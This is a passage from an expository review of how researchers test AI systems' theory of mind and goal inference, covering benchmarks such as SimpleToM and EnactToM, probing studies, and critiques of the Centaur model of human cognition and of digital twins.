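The models were right 71% of the time when asked which blocks the director could see. When asked which block to move, without reasoning in writing first, they were right only 12% of the time and chose the hidden block 78% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro got all twelve scenes right, Claude Opus 4.7 got one, and the other seven models got none. The average rose to 59% when a single prompt asked first what the director could see and then which block to move, though GPT-5.4 still got none right.

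Zhang and colleagues also ran the agreement trials, in which they removed the partition or moved the director to the model's side of the table, so that the largest block in the picture was the right answer. All seven models they tested this way chose correctly in at least eleven of twelve scenes, so they could evidently see the blocks and follow the instruction. Most also had some idea of what the director could see, but they didn't use it when choosing a block. An evaluator who asked only about visibility would have missed this failure.

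People make the same mistake. In a related experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, adults reached for the hidden object 24% of the time and young children 52%. The study's main comparison with people is less helpful because it uses the gap between the scores on the two questions. Kimi K2.6 got five of twelve visibility questions right and none of the moves, a gap of 42 percentage points. The adult gap is about 44 points, so Kimi ranks as the most adult-like of the nine models by this measure. Gemini 3.0 Pro ranks as the least adult-like because it made no mistakes and so has a gap of zero.

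The second task is closer to BIB. The nine models described short silent animations of two triangles. In some clips one triangle tricks or coaxes the other, in some it chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift at random. BIB has no equivalent of these random clips, in which the agents have no goal. Three language models then scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The descriptions averaged 0.9 for the random clips, 2.0 for the chasing and following clips, and 2.3 for the tricking and coaxing clips. The published average for typical adults on the tricking and coaxing clips is 4.3.

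The models distinguished drifting from purposeful movement, but they rarely described the triangles as trying to influence each other's minds. The format may explain part of this. People watched a video, while the models got a grid of sixteen stills, spaced more than a second apart, from a clip of about twenty seconds. When the researchers numbered the stills, five models attributed more intention to tricking than to chasing, and more to chasing than to drifting, whereas none did without the numbers.

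In a further control, four models were given the clips in reverse, and their average scores hardly changed. Reversal is a good test of whether an observer tracks goals, because a chase played backward puts the pursuer in front. An observer that tracks goals should then describe the clip differently, while one that responds only to two shapes moving close together need not. The scores can't show whether the descriptions changed, because they measure how much intention a description attributes and how apt it is, and two different stories could score the same. A more direct test would be to ask which triangle is chasing the other and check whether the answer flips when the clip is reversed.

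Stronger models have appeared since, but current vision-language models seem to have no published scores on BIB or AGENT. The closest results concern physics. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) cites earlier work in which multimodal language models scored close to chance on violation-of-expectation tests with objects. Some video models that predict abstract features of upcoming frames, rather than every pixel, did better.

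To run BIB on a current model, an evaluator could use the procedure that Shu and colleagues used with people. Each person saw one ending and rated how surprising it was from 0 to 100. The model would have to judge each ending in a separate session so it couldn't compare the two. The evaluator should also generate new episodes, because BIB's videos have been public since 2021.

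## Asking the observer for more than the next action

A rating of surprise, like any other prediction, shows which ending the observer expected but not why. To learn more, an evaluator can ask the observer what the agent wants, ask what the agent would do if it wanted something else, or give the observer a task that requires knowing the agent's goal. Researchers with access to the observer's internal states can also look for a representation of the goal and try changing it.

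### From goals to actions and back

An observer with a goal variable can use it both to predict actions from a goal and to infer a goal from actions. If the same knowledge produces both answers, they should be consistent. An evaluator can check for consistency without knowing the right answers, which helps when the observed agents are people.

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) treat a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behavior. They argue that such a model should be coherent, abstract and consistent, and ran one study on each property.

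The study of coherence tests whether the observer combines costs, desires and beliefs systematically. In its setting, ContainerWorld, a character named Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The prompt states the actual contents, Jason's beliefs and his tastes, and the observer must say which container he would open.

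Jason should cross the room only if he believes that the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. If he likes only apples, he has to believe that the box holds only oranges and that the basket holds either apples or both fruits. Two of the nine possible combinations of beliefs meet this condition.

| What Jason likes | Possible combinations of beliefs | Combinations that send him to the basket |
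|---|---|---|
| Both fruits | 9 | 0 |
| Only apples | 9 | 2 |
| Only oranges | 9 | 2 |

"Box" is therefore the right answer in 23 of 27 cases, or 85%. The actual contents don't affect where Jason goes, so the share is the same across all 243 prompts. Only 36 of them are conflict trials for the rule "he opens the nearer container".

The researchers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several small programs. One combined beliefs, desires and costs, and the others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program's most closely. They matched those of the program that always answers "box" less closely, so GPT-4o must have correctly predicted in some cases that Jason would go to the basket.

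The study of abstraction repeats the test in a setting that looks different but has the same structure. In MovieWorld, the character is at a foreign film festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. The films can be action, romance or both, and the character has to wait instead of walk. GPT-4o's answers again matched the full program best, but less closely than before. Muchovej and colleagues then correlated the probabilities it gave in one world with those it gave in the other. They did the same for questions that give the action and ask for the mental state behind it.

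| What GPT-4o had to work out | Questions per world | Correlation between worlds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| The character's beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The character's desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

An observer that applied one abstract model to both worlds should have produced correlations close to 1. The low correlation for actions is evidence against such a model, but a sensible observer could also give different answers in the two worlds despite their similar structure. Someone who would walk 50 steps for an apple might not wait another 85 minutes for an action film.

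The figure for desires is harder to interpret because Jason's choice often reveals little about his tastes. If he believes the box holds both fruits, he'll open it whatever his tastes. Of the 18 combinations of beliefs and an action, four identify his tastes and another four rule out one of the three possibilities. Five reveal nothing about his tastes, and in the remaining five he does something he should never do given his beliefs. The answer to many questions therefore depends on the observer's prior assumptions, which may reasonably differ between fruit and films.

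The high correlation for beliefs is also ambiguous. Since the prompts give the actual contents, an observer that always answered that the character believes the truth would give perfectly matching answers across the two worlds.

The study of consistency compares predictions and inferences within each world. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples. An observer predicts that he'll open the basket with a probability of 95% if he likes only apples, and 10% if he likes only oranges or both. If it considers the three tastes equally likely and then sees him open the basket, it should conclude that he likes only apples with a probability of

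0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 83%

The researchers calculated such figures from GPT-4o's own predictions and compared them with its answers to direct questions about Jason's mental state. They also used a more lenient check, giving GPT-4o the mental state it had inferred and testing whether it would then predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores they expected from a consistent observer on both checks and in both worlds. The researchers conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. The results don't establish this, since an observer can be imperfectly consistent and still draw on some of the same knowledge for both answers.

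The lenient check also needs separate scores for the two actions. An observer that predicts actions perfectly but picks Jason's beliefs and tastes at random would pass 85% of the time when he opened the box, because most mental states lead to that action, but only 15% of the time when he opened the basket.

A perfect consistency score wouldn't prove much on its own. An observer that predicts "left" for the robot with the colored blocks, and says the robot wants to go left, is consistent. It stays consistent after somebody swaps the blocks, even though all its predictions are then wrong. An observer that concluded Anna hates coffee but is very bad at avoiding it would also be consistent. Consistency is useful alongside accuracy on conflict trials, where it can show whether correct predictions and correct inferences come from one model or from two separate sets of habits.

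Muchovej and colleagues tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. They expect other language models to behave similarly, but the results don't show how current models would do.

### If the agent wanted something else

The simplest way to ask a counterfactual question is in words, such as "Where would the robot go if it wanted the blue block?" An observer can answer this with the rule "it goes to whatever the question mentions", so a better question requires the observer to combine the new goal with something it has learned about this agent. Suppose the robot has repeatedly given up on a red block ten steps away. Would it fetch a blue block twelve steps away if it valued blue as much as it now values red? The right answer is no, and the observer can reach it only by using what it has seen of how far the robot is willing to walk. With a planning agent, the evaluator can confirm the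 answer by changing the reward function and running the program.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes an observer whose model of the agent can be edited directly. The observer watches simulated pedestrians walk among 24 destinations, four in each of six categories, such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed. For each walk, the simulator picks a category according to those preferences, then a destination in that category that the pedestrian believes is open.

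One part of the observer estimates the pedestrian's preferences from ten earlier walks. Another estimates which places the pedestrian believes are open by comparing those walks with five recent ones. For example, someone who has stopped going to a favorite café may think it has closed. The last part predicts the destination from these two estimates and the current walk so far. It never receives the earlier walks, so they can affect its prediction only through the two estimates. The researchers call this a bottleneck. They trained the observer on the true preferences, beliefs and destinations from the simulator.

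Halfway through a walk, the observer identified the right destination 36% of the time. An inverse planner built on the fact that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route was right 35% of the time, and predictions based only on past visits were right 12% of the time.

The researchers then replaced one person's estimated preferences with another's, for example those of someone going to class with those of someone looking for food. This raised the predicted probability of the new category by an average of about 15 percentage points when they used typical preferences from the observer's own estimates, and about 34 points when they used handwritten preferences for that category alone.

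Part of this result follows from the architecture. The last part of the network takes the estimated preferences as an input, so anyone can edit them without changing the estimated beliefs or the current walk. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the prediction will move toward food. The network had to learn that, though training on labeled preferences made it easy. The experiment shows that the labeled variable affects predictions as intended, but not that a network trained only to predict destinations would develop such a variable.

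Edits to beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's actual destination as closed, the observer's predicted probability for that destination fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. In the simulator, nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero.

The researchers also trained a version without the part that estimates beliefs, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full version's. Removing the part that estimates preferences lowered accuracy substantially. The researchers welcome the result about beliefs because it means that including an editable belief variable doesn't reduce accuracy. But it also means that one couldn't have told from the accuracy score whether the observer took beliefs into account. False beliefs were rare in the simulation,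 and half a walk is enough to tell roughly where someone is heading.

The observer's estimates of the pedestrians' beliefs were right for 76% of entries. No pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so always guessing that they thought every place was open would have been right at least 79% of the time. Unlike that guess, the observer detected some false beliefs, so the researchers emphasize a measure based only on those.

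In a harder test, the researchers gave the simulated pedestrian the edited preferences or beliefs and let the simulator pick a new destination. The observer's top guess was correct in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the simulation, and its top five guesses included the new destination in 33% to 47%. Random guessing would give 4% for the top guess and 21% for the top five. Even a perfect observer wouldn't reach 100%, because the simulator picks at random. If a pedestrian likes four food places equally, the best possible guess is right a quarter of the time. An evaluator can estimate the best possible accuracy by running the simulator many times with the same mental state and counting how often it picks the most common destination.

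### Acting on the inference

People who can predict what someone will do usually use that prediction when they act. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators can't assume this of language models. They distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt to them. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many fewer points a player scores than it would have with the best possible reply to its partner.

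The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a scripted agent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the agent's move is Rock, the best reply is always Paper, and a player that chooses at random has an average regret of 1 point per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
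|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played only about as well as a random player. Its accuracy isn't impressive in itself, since the rule "it repeats its last move" predicts this partner perfectly after the first round. The partner has no goal, so the experiment tests whether a model adapts to a fixed policy.

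The distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a small reasoning model, shows the opposite pattern, playing much better than its predictions would have allowed. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling, but a player can do well here without predicting its partner, by repeating whatever won last time. Good play therefore doesn't prove inference either. One remedy is to change the scoring partway through so that losing throws earn the point. A player that expects Rock can switch to Scissors at once, while one that has only learned that Paper wins has to learn again which throw scores.

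An evaluator testing whether an observer understands goals could ask what the robot is trying to get, then let the observer open one of two doors to help the robot get it. An observer that answers "the red block" but opens the door to the blue one isn't using its answer to choose the door. The doors should change position each time so that the observer can't learn which one to open by trial and error.

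*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap without having the models act. The test has 1,147 two-sentence stories, each with three questions. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing scores 50% on each question.

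| Model | What the character knows | What the character will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

A model that answered as if Mary knew everything the reader knows would get every question about behavior and reasonableness wrong, which could explain the scores far below 50%. The wording may also lower the scores, since "reasonable" can refer to what Mary knew or to how things turned out. Gu and colleagues report that people's answers to the three questions were more consistent.

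The high scores in the first column also call for caution, because the main character is unaware of the key fact in every story, so a model that always answers "no" gets 100% on that question. Stories in which Mary has already looked inside the can would provide the missing conflict trials. The gap is still informative, because it is inconsistent to answer that Mary doesn't know about the mold and then predict that she will report it.

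Studies divide these abilities differently. Gu and colleagues call predicting Mary's behavior "applied" theory of mind, and *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark built on conversations, classifies forecasting as functional theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues would count both as literal, because the model only answers questions about someone else. An evaluator should say whether "use" means that the observer makes a further prediction or chooses its own action.

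*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the choices they made themselves. Two or more agents share a simulated household, but each has private information, access to only some rooms and a limited number of messages. An agent might have to tell a partner which cabinet to use before the partner puts something in the wrong one. After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agents what their partners knew. On a set of hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task, but they answered the questions about their partners' knowledge correctly 45% of the time on average.

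One of those figures requires success three times in a row, while the other is an average over single attempts. The table uses single attempts for both.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard: right about partners | Hard tasks completed | Hard: right about partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
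| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The gap is large on the hard tasks, but on the standard ones, five of the seven models completed tasks at least as often as they answered correctly. This is partly because the program that wrote the hard tasks worked from examples that current models had failed to complete 90% of the time, compared with 80% for the standard tasks. That selects for tasks that are hard to complete, but not for hard questions about partners. Completing a task also takes many correct steps in a row, while each question takes one answer.

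The failures are better evidence that the models weren't using what they knew. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of them and attributed 37 to poor coordination, such as telling a partner which cabinet was right only after the partner had used the wrong one. They had also checked that agents could complete every task when each agent had all the private information, so the tasks weren't physically impossible.

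*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can choose the same word from a list of four without communicating, and one current model did well. Suppose one copy plays a chef and the other a sailor, and the words are "recipe", "anchor", "fish" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "fish" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows the other's job, the chef should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows, both should ignore their own jobs and choose "time".

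Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's job. When neither knew, it did poorly unless prompted to consider who the other player was and what they knew. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, succeeded only 20% to 30% of the time when only one player knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the word lists, which may have given it an advantage. Every model played with a copy of itself, so the two copies could agree because they shared habits. Pairing different models would show whether a player can adapt to a partner with different habits.

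### Looking inside the observer

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's internal activity. To test for a goal, researchers run the observer on many episodes with known goals, record its activity, train the probe on some episodes and test it on the rest. If the probe can distinguish robots whose goal is red from robots whose goal is blue, the activity contains information about the goal.

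A probe can rely on surface cues just as an observer can. If the red block is always on the left in the probe's training episodes, the probe may only be detecting "left", so it needs its own conflict trials. A probe may also use information that the observer retains but doesn't use. A network that has observed the robot probably retains where the robot went, and the probe could infer the goal from that even if the network never does.

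An intervention tests whether the observer uses the information the probe found. The researcher shifts the observer's activity in the direction the probe associates with "wants blue", then checks the observer's predictions in several layouts.

| Layout | Prediction before the edit | After, if the edit changed the goal | After, if the edit only favored "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on the left, blue on the right | Left | Right | Right |
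| Red on the right, blue on the left | Right | Left | Right |
| Red on the left, blue on the right behind a wall | Left | Up, around the wall | Right |

Both explanations make the same prediction for the first layout, so it can't distinguish them. The researcher should also try edits of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance can change a network's answers. Questions about where the walls are should get the same answers as before.

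The best-known work of this kind on language models concerns beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters. Their probes could separately detect what the character believed and what was true. Shifting the models' activity along the directions they had found changed performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks they hadn't used to train the probes. This suggests that the models use these representations, though a changed score is weaker evidence than a specific answer changing as intended.

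Later in 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to more models. They found that representations of other people's beliefs were more reliable in larger models, but were sensitive to prompt changes that shouldn't matter. Representations of what was true were more stable.

Researchers have also tested what networks learn about a domain's rules when trained only to predict. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal representation of the board, it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that networks trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly but did much worse when faced with valid but unusual detours. A street map reconstructed from their predictions was full of impossible streets. In 2025, Vafa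 and colleagues found that networks could predict the orbits of planets accurately without learning a law of force that carried over to new problems.

Variety in the training data seems to explain much of the difference. An Othello network trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games didn't. Good players, like taxi drivers, visit only a small share of the possible situations. An observer trained only on agents that behave sensibly in ordinary layouts could likewise predict them well without forming a goal variable that works elsewhere.

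Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that alters a language model's representation of another player's belief during a cooperative game in which nobody has asked about beliefs. If the model then changed its play to fit the new belief, that would show that the representation guides its choices as well as its answers.

### When the test itself causes the failure

A critic can object that poor results on these tests reflect the prompt, or some demand unrelated to understanding goals. The strongest support for this objection comes from SimpleToM. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its score for predicting behavior rose from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging behavior from 25% to 84%. The reminder only repeated the model's earlier answer, so the model could evidently reason from the character's knowledge to her behavior.

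But the reminder also tells the model that Mary's knowledge matters. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, divide the use of theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether someone's mental state matters and then reasoning about it correctly. They argue that most tests for language models cover only the reasoning, because the question gives away that beliefs matter. To check this, they took two difficult benchmarks and asked models how many levels of belief each question involved (what one person thinks another person thinks, for example). GPT-4o was nearly perfect at this, so its wrong answers on those benchmarks must mostly come from faulty reasoning. SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do doesn't mention her knowledge, so without a reminder the model has to notice for itself that her knowledge matters.

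Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score for predicting behavior from 50% to 63%, less than the 83% it reached after the reminder. In one story, Emily's neighbor sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would stay away because of the danger, without considering how the neighbor could know about the snake.

An evaluator can fairly give a model a reminder when the claim is only that the model can reason from knowledge to behavior. If the claim is that an assistant will do so in ordinary use, the evaluator has to leave the reminder out, because users won't supply one.

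In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) compared several kinds of help on three small open models. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B predicted behavior correctly 29% of the time without help and 63% with a reminder. Showing it an answered example instead raised this score to 66%, but lowered its score for judging behavior from 26% to 14%. Saxena and colleagues point out that such gains show ordinary prompting understates what a model can do, but don't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed. An example can also teach a model a pattern in the answers, and in SimpleToM the right action is always what someone who doesn't know would do.

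How researchers collect a model's answers can matter as much as the help they give it. Saxena and colleagues scored the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each possible answer, and found that it judged behavior correctly 26% of the time without help. Gu and colleagues had reported 55% for the same model on the same test.

An observer can still fail when it has nothing left to infer. Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move in every round of Rock, Paper, Scissors, yet its regret was still 0.24 points per round. Regret fell to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed that the model should maximize its score, and to 0.10 when that same prompt left out the payoff table. The researchers suspect that the model had trouble reasoning over long prompts, which has little to do with understanding a partner.

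An evaluator can separate these causes by giving the same task with different amounts of help. In the task with the doors, the observer would first get no help, then a general instruction to consider what the robot wants, then a reminder of its own answer about the goal, and finally the robot's true goal. If the observer opens the wrong door even when it knows the true goal, the problem is in the task or the observer's planning. If it succeeds only after a reminder of its correct answer, it had inferred the goal but wasn't using it. If it needs the true goal, it probably hadn't inferred the goal. People should get the same versions, since they too sometimes fail to use what they know.

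## Judging AI models of people

An evaluator can check an observer's answer about a scripted agent's goal by reading the agent's code, but a person has no code to read. Suppose a phone app predicts how Daniel drives to work. He crosses the river by the old bridge on 190 of 200 working days. The app predicts his route correctly on 95% of days, which is no better than always predicting the old bridge.

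Location data don't show why Daniel takes the bridge. He probably has several aims at once, such as reaching the office by nine, dropping his daughter at school and avoiding tolls, and their priority may change when he is late. On many mornings he may drive the usual way without weighing any of them. He also makes mistakes. If he means to go to the dentist but turns toward the bridge out of habit, the app's prediction of "bridge" is right about his behavior but wrong about his goal. An evaluator therefore needs two answer keys, one for behavior and one for goals.

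An observer can predict behavior fairly well from routine alone. ROTE, which fits short programs to an agent's behavior without inferring goals, predicted human players in a grid world about as well as other people did. Other researchers have trained a model to predict people's choices across many psychology experiments, and it too may predict those choices without understanding the goals behind them.

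### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on records of psychology experiments. The training data, called Psych-101, contains text transcripts of 160 experiments, covering 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw, what they chose and what happened next. In a *two-armed bandit* experiment, for instance, the participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

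The researchers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and added new parameters equal to 0.15% of the model's size. They trained these to predict only the participants' choices, using data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and keeping the rest for testing.

Centaur's score is its average *negative log-likelihood*, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

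| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The story (flying carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The structure (three slot machines instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

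Part of this lead may come from how the researchers fitted the specialized models. They used a single set of parameters per model for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. For the test with three slot machines, they reused parameters from an experiment with two, and the predictions were barely better than guessing. Centaur's advantage over Llama is easier to interpret because both read the same transcripts.

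Binz and colleagues also used a study in which participants predicted the moves of players in economic games, where some players were people and others were artificial agents with matched statistics. Like the original participants, Centaur did much better with the human players, predicting their moves with 64% accuracy, compared with 35% for the artificial agents. This suggests that it has absorbed expectations suited to people in particular, which could be about their goals or about the order in which they tend to vary their moves.

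None of these tests varies what the participants want. Psychologists usually give everyone in an experiment the same goal, such as winning as much money as possible, so a model can predict ten million such choices without having to infer that one person's goal differs from another's.

### Removing the instructions

If the experimenter sets the goal in the instructions, removing them is one way to test whether Centaur uses that goal. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the prompts for the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one version they deleted the instructions. In another they also deleted the description of each trial, leaving only the participant's string of choices. In a third they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever the rest of the text said.

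Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false ones. With only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But it predicted people's choices significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

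The result with only the choices is the strongest part of this evidence. A model given no information about the slot machines, trees or payouts can't identify what anyone is trying to achieve, yet this one outscored models designed for the task.

The other two versions are weaker tests of understanding. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees with different amounts of leaves and branches. Without the instructions, the transcript still shows that a participant rejected a tree, got 0 points and would have gotten 50 by accepting it. A reader could work out the task from a few lines like that.

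The order to answer "J" has a different problem. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript shows a participant who has been pressing other keys all along. A person who understood both the order and the transcript would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order and would predict that this would continue. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers despite such an instruction, but Liu and Ding had scored it on whether it matched people's choices, right or wrong.

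A fairer conflict trial would change the goal and the behavior together. Psychologists could ask some participants to win as little money as possible on the same slot machines. An observer that used the instructions would predict from the first trial that these people will avoid a machine known to pay well. An observer that relied on habits learned from Psych-101 would need to see several odd choices before it predicted this.

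### What the predictions depend on

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur beat specialized models even without any description of the task, and on other tasks it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices.

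A broader test produced different results. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. Several matched the researchers' reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Oh and Gobet then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over chance remained, averaged over eight of the models.

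| What the model could read | Advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The same layout, with vague words in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| A minimal instruction and the earlier choices | −26% |

A negative figure means the models did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the sequence of choices isn't enough, and that the models depend mostly on what participants saw and were told about their results. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two sequential tasks both studies covered, but not on average.

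These results count against the claim that such models only continue a sequence. They are weaker evidence about how much information the sequence contains. A model may do worse than chance because a transcript that says "some points" on every line is unlike anything in its training data. To measure what the earlier choices alone can predict, researchers would have to train a model on only those choices.

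A model can also use what people saw and won without understanding their goal. For example, the rule "repeat a choice that won, otherwise switch" depends only on the payouts. The row without instructions is the most relevant to goals, and there the models lost only 16% of their advantage. They had trained on these experiments and could probably recognize each one from its trials, so they had little need for instructions stating the participants' aim.

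The Centaur team had not responded to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's study. The closest thing to a reply is a later paper by many of the same researchers, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). They tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data and found that it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). Memorizing particular experiments therefore can't fully explain Centaur's success. But people also tend to repeat or alternate their choices in new experiments, so Centaur could still be using those tendencies as shortcuts.

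How well the gain from training carries over to new experiments may depend on the model's size. On familiar experiments, all fourteen of Oh and Gobet's trained models beat the best untrained model in their study, but only three did so on new experiments.

### Predicting a choice and producing one

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) points out that a model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A person playing the better machine notices the swap a few rounds later and changes machines once. The rule "same choice as last time" predicts that person correctly in every round but one, yet it would never change machines if it played the game itself.

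The researchers had Centaur both predict players' choices and play the game itself. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it had to play from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine throughout. We would expect this from a model that relies on a player's past choices. Those choices already reflect the payouts, so the model can predict the next one without responding to the payouts itself. When the model makes the choices, they no longer carry that information. However, a simple learning program simulated the players in this game, so the test shows less about people than it seems to.

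The two teams disagree about how Centaur plays another slot-machine game, in which people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues did not find that Centaur explored more when more rounds were left. They measured how often it chose the better machine at each point in the game, a more detailed check than its average winnings. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

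On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Other critics, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, got it to recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reprinted *Science* news story.

These failures matter to anyone who wants to use Centaur in place of participants. They matter less when researchers use it as a benchmark to find what a simpler model misses. Binz and colleagues did this with an experiment in which people chose between two products using four experts' ratings. A language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule missed. In all of them, people had followed a better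 expert over the majority. A revised rule that combines the two considerations fit the data as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, offers an explanation that people can understand.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the word "cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur as a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary language models, given written information about one of Centaur's main tasks, came close to Centaur's fit without any training on people's choices. The paper warns against inferring a human-like process from human-like output. Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind.

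### Digital twins

Centaur predicts how people behave in an experiment, while a *digital twin* is supposed to answer as one particular person would. Companies hope to survey digital twins instead of customers, and the appeal depends on whether the twins capture what makes each customer different.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues built AI models, or "twins", of members of a US survey panel from each person's answers to a long series of earlier questions. They then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data helped the twins rank people, but didn't substantially improve predictions of anyone's exact answer.

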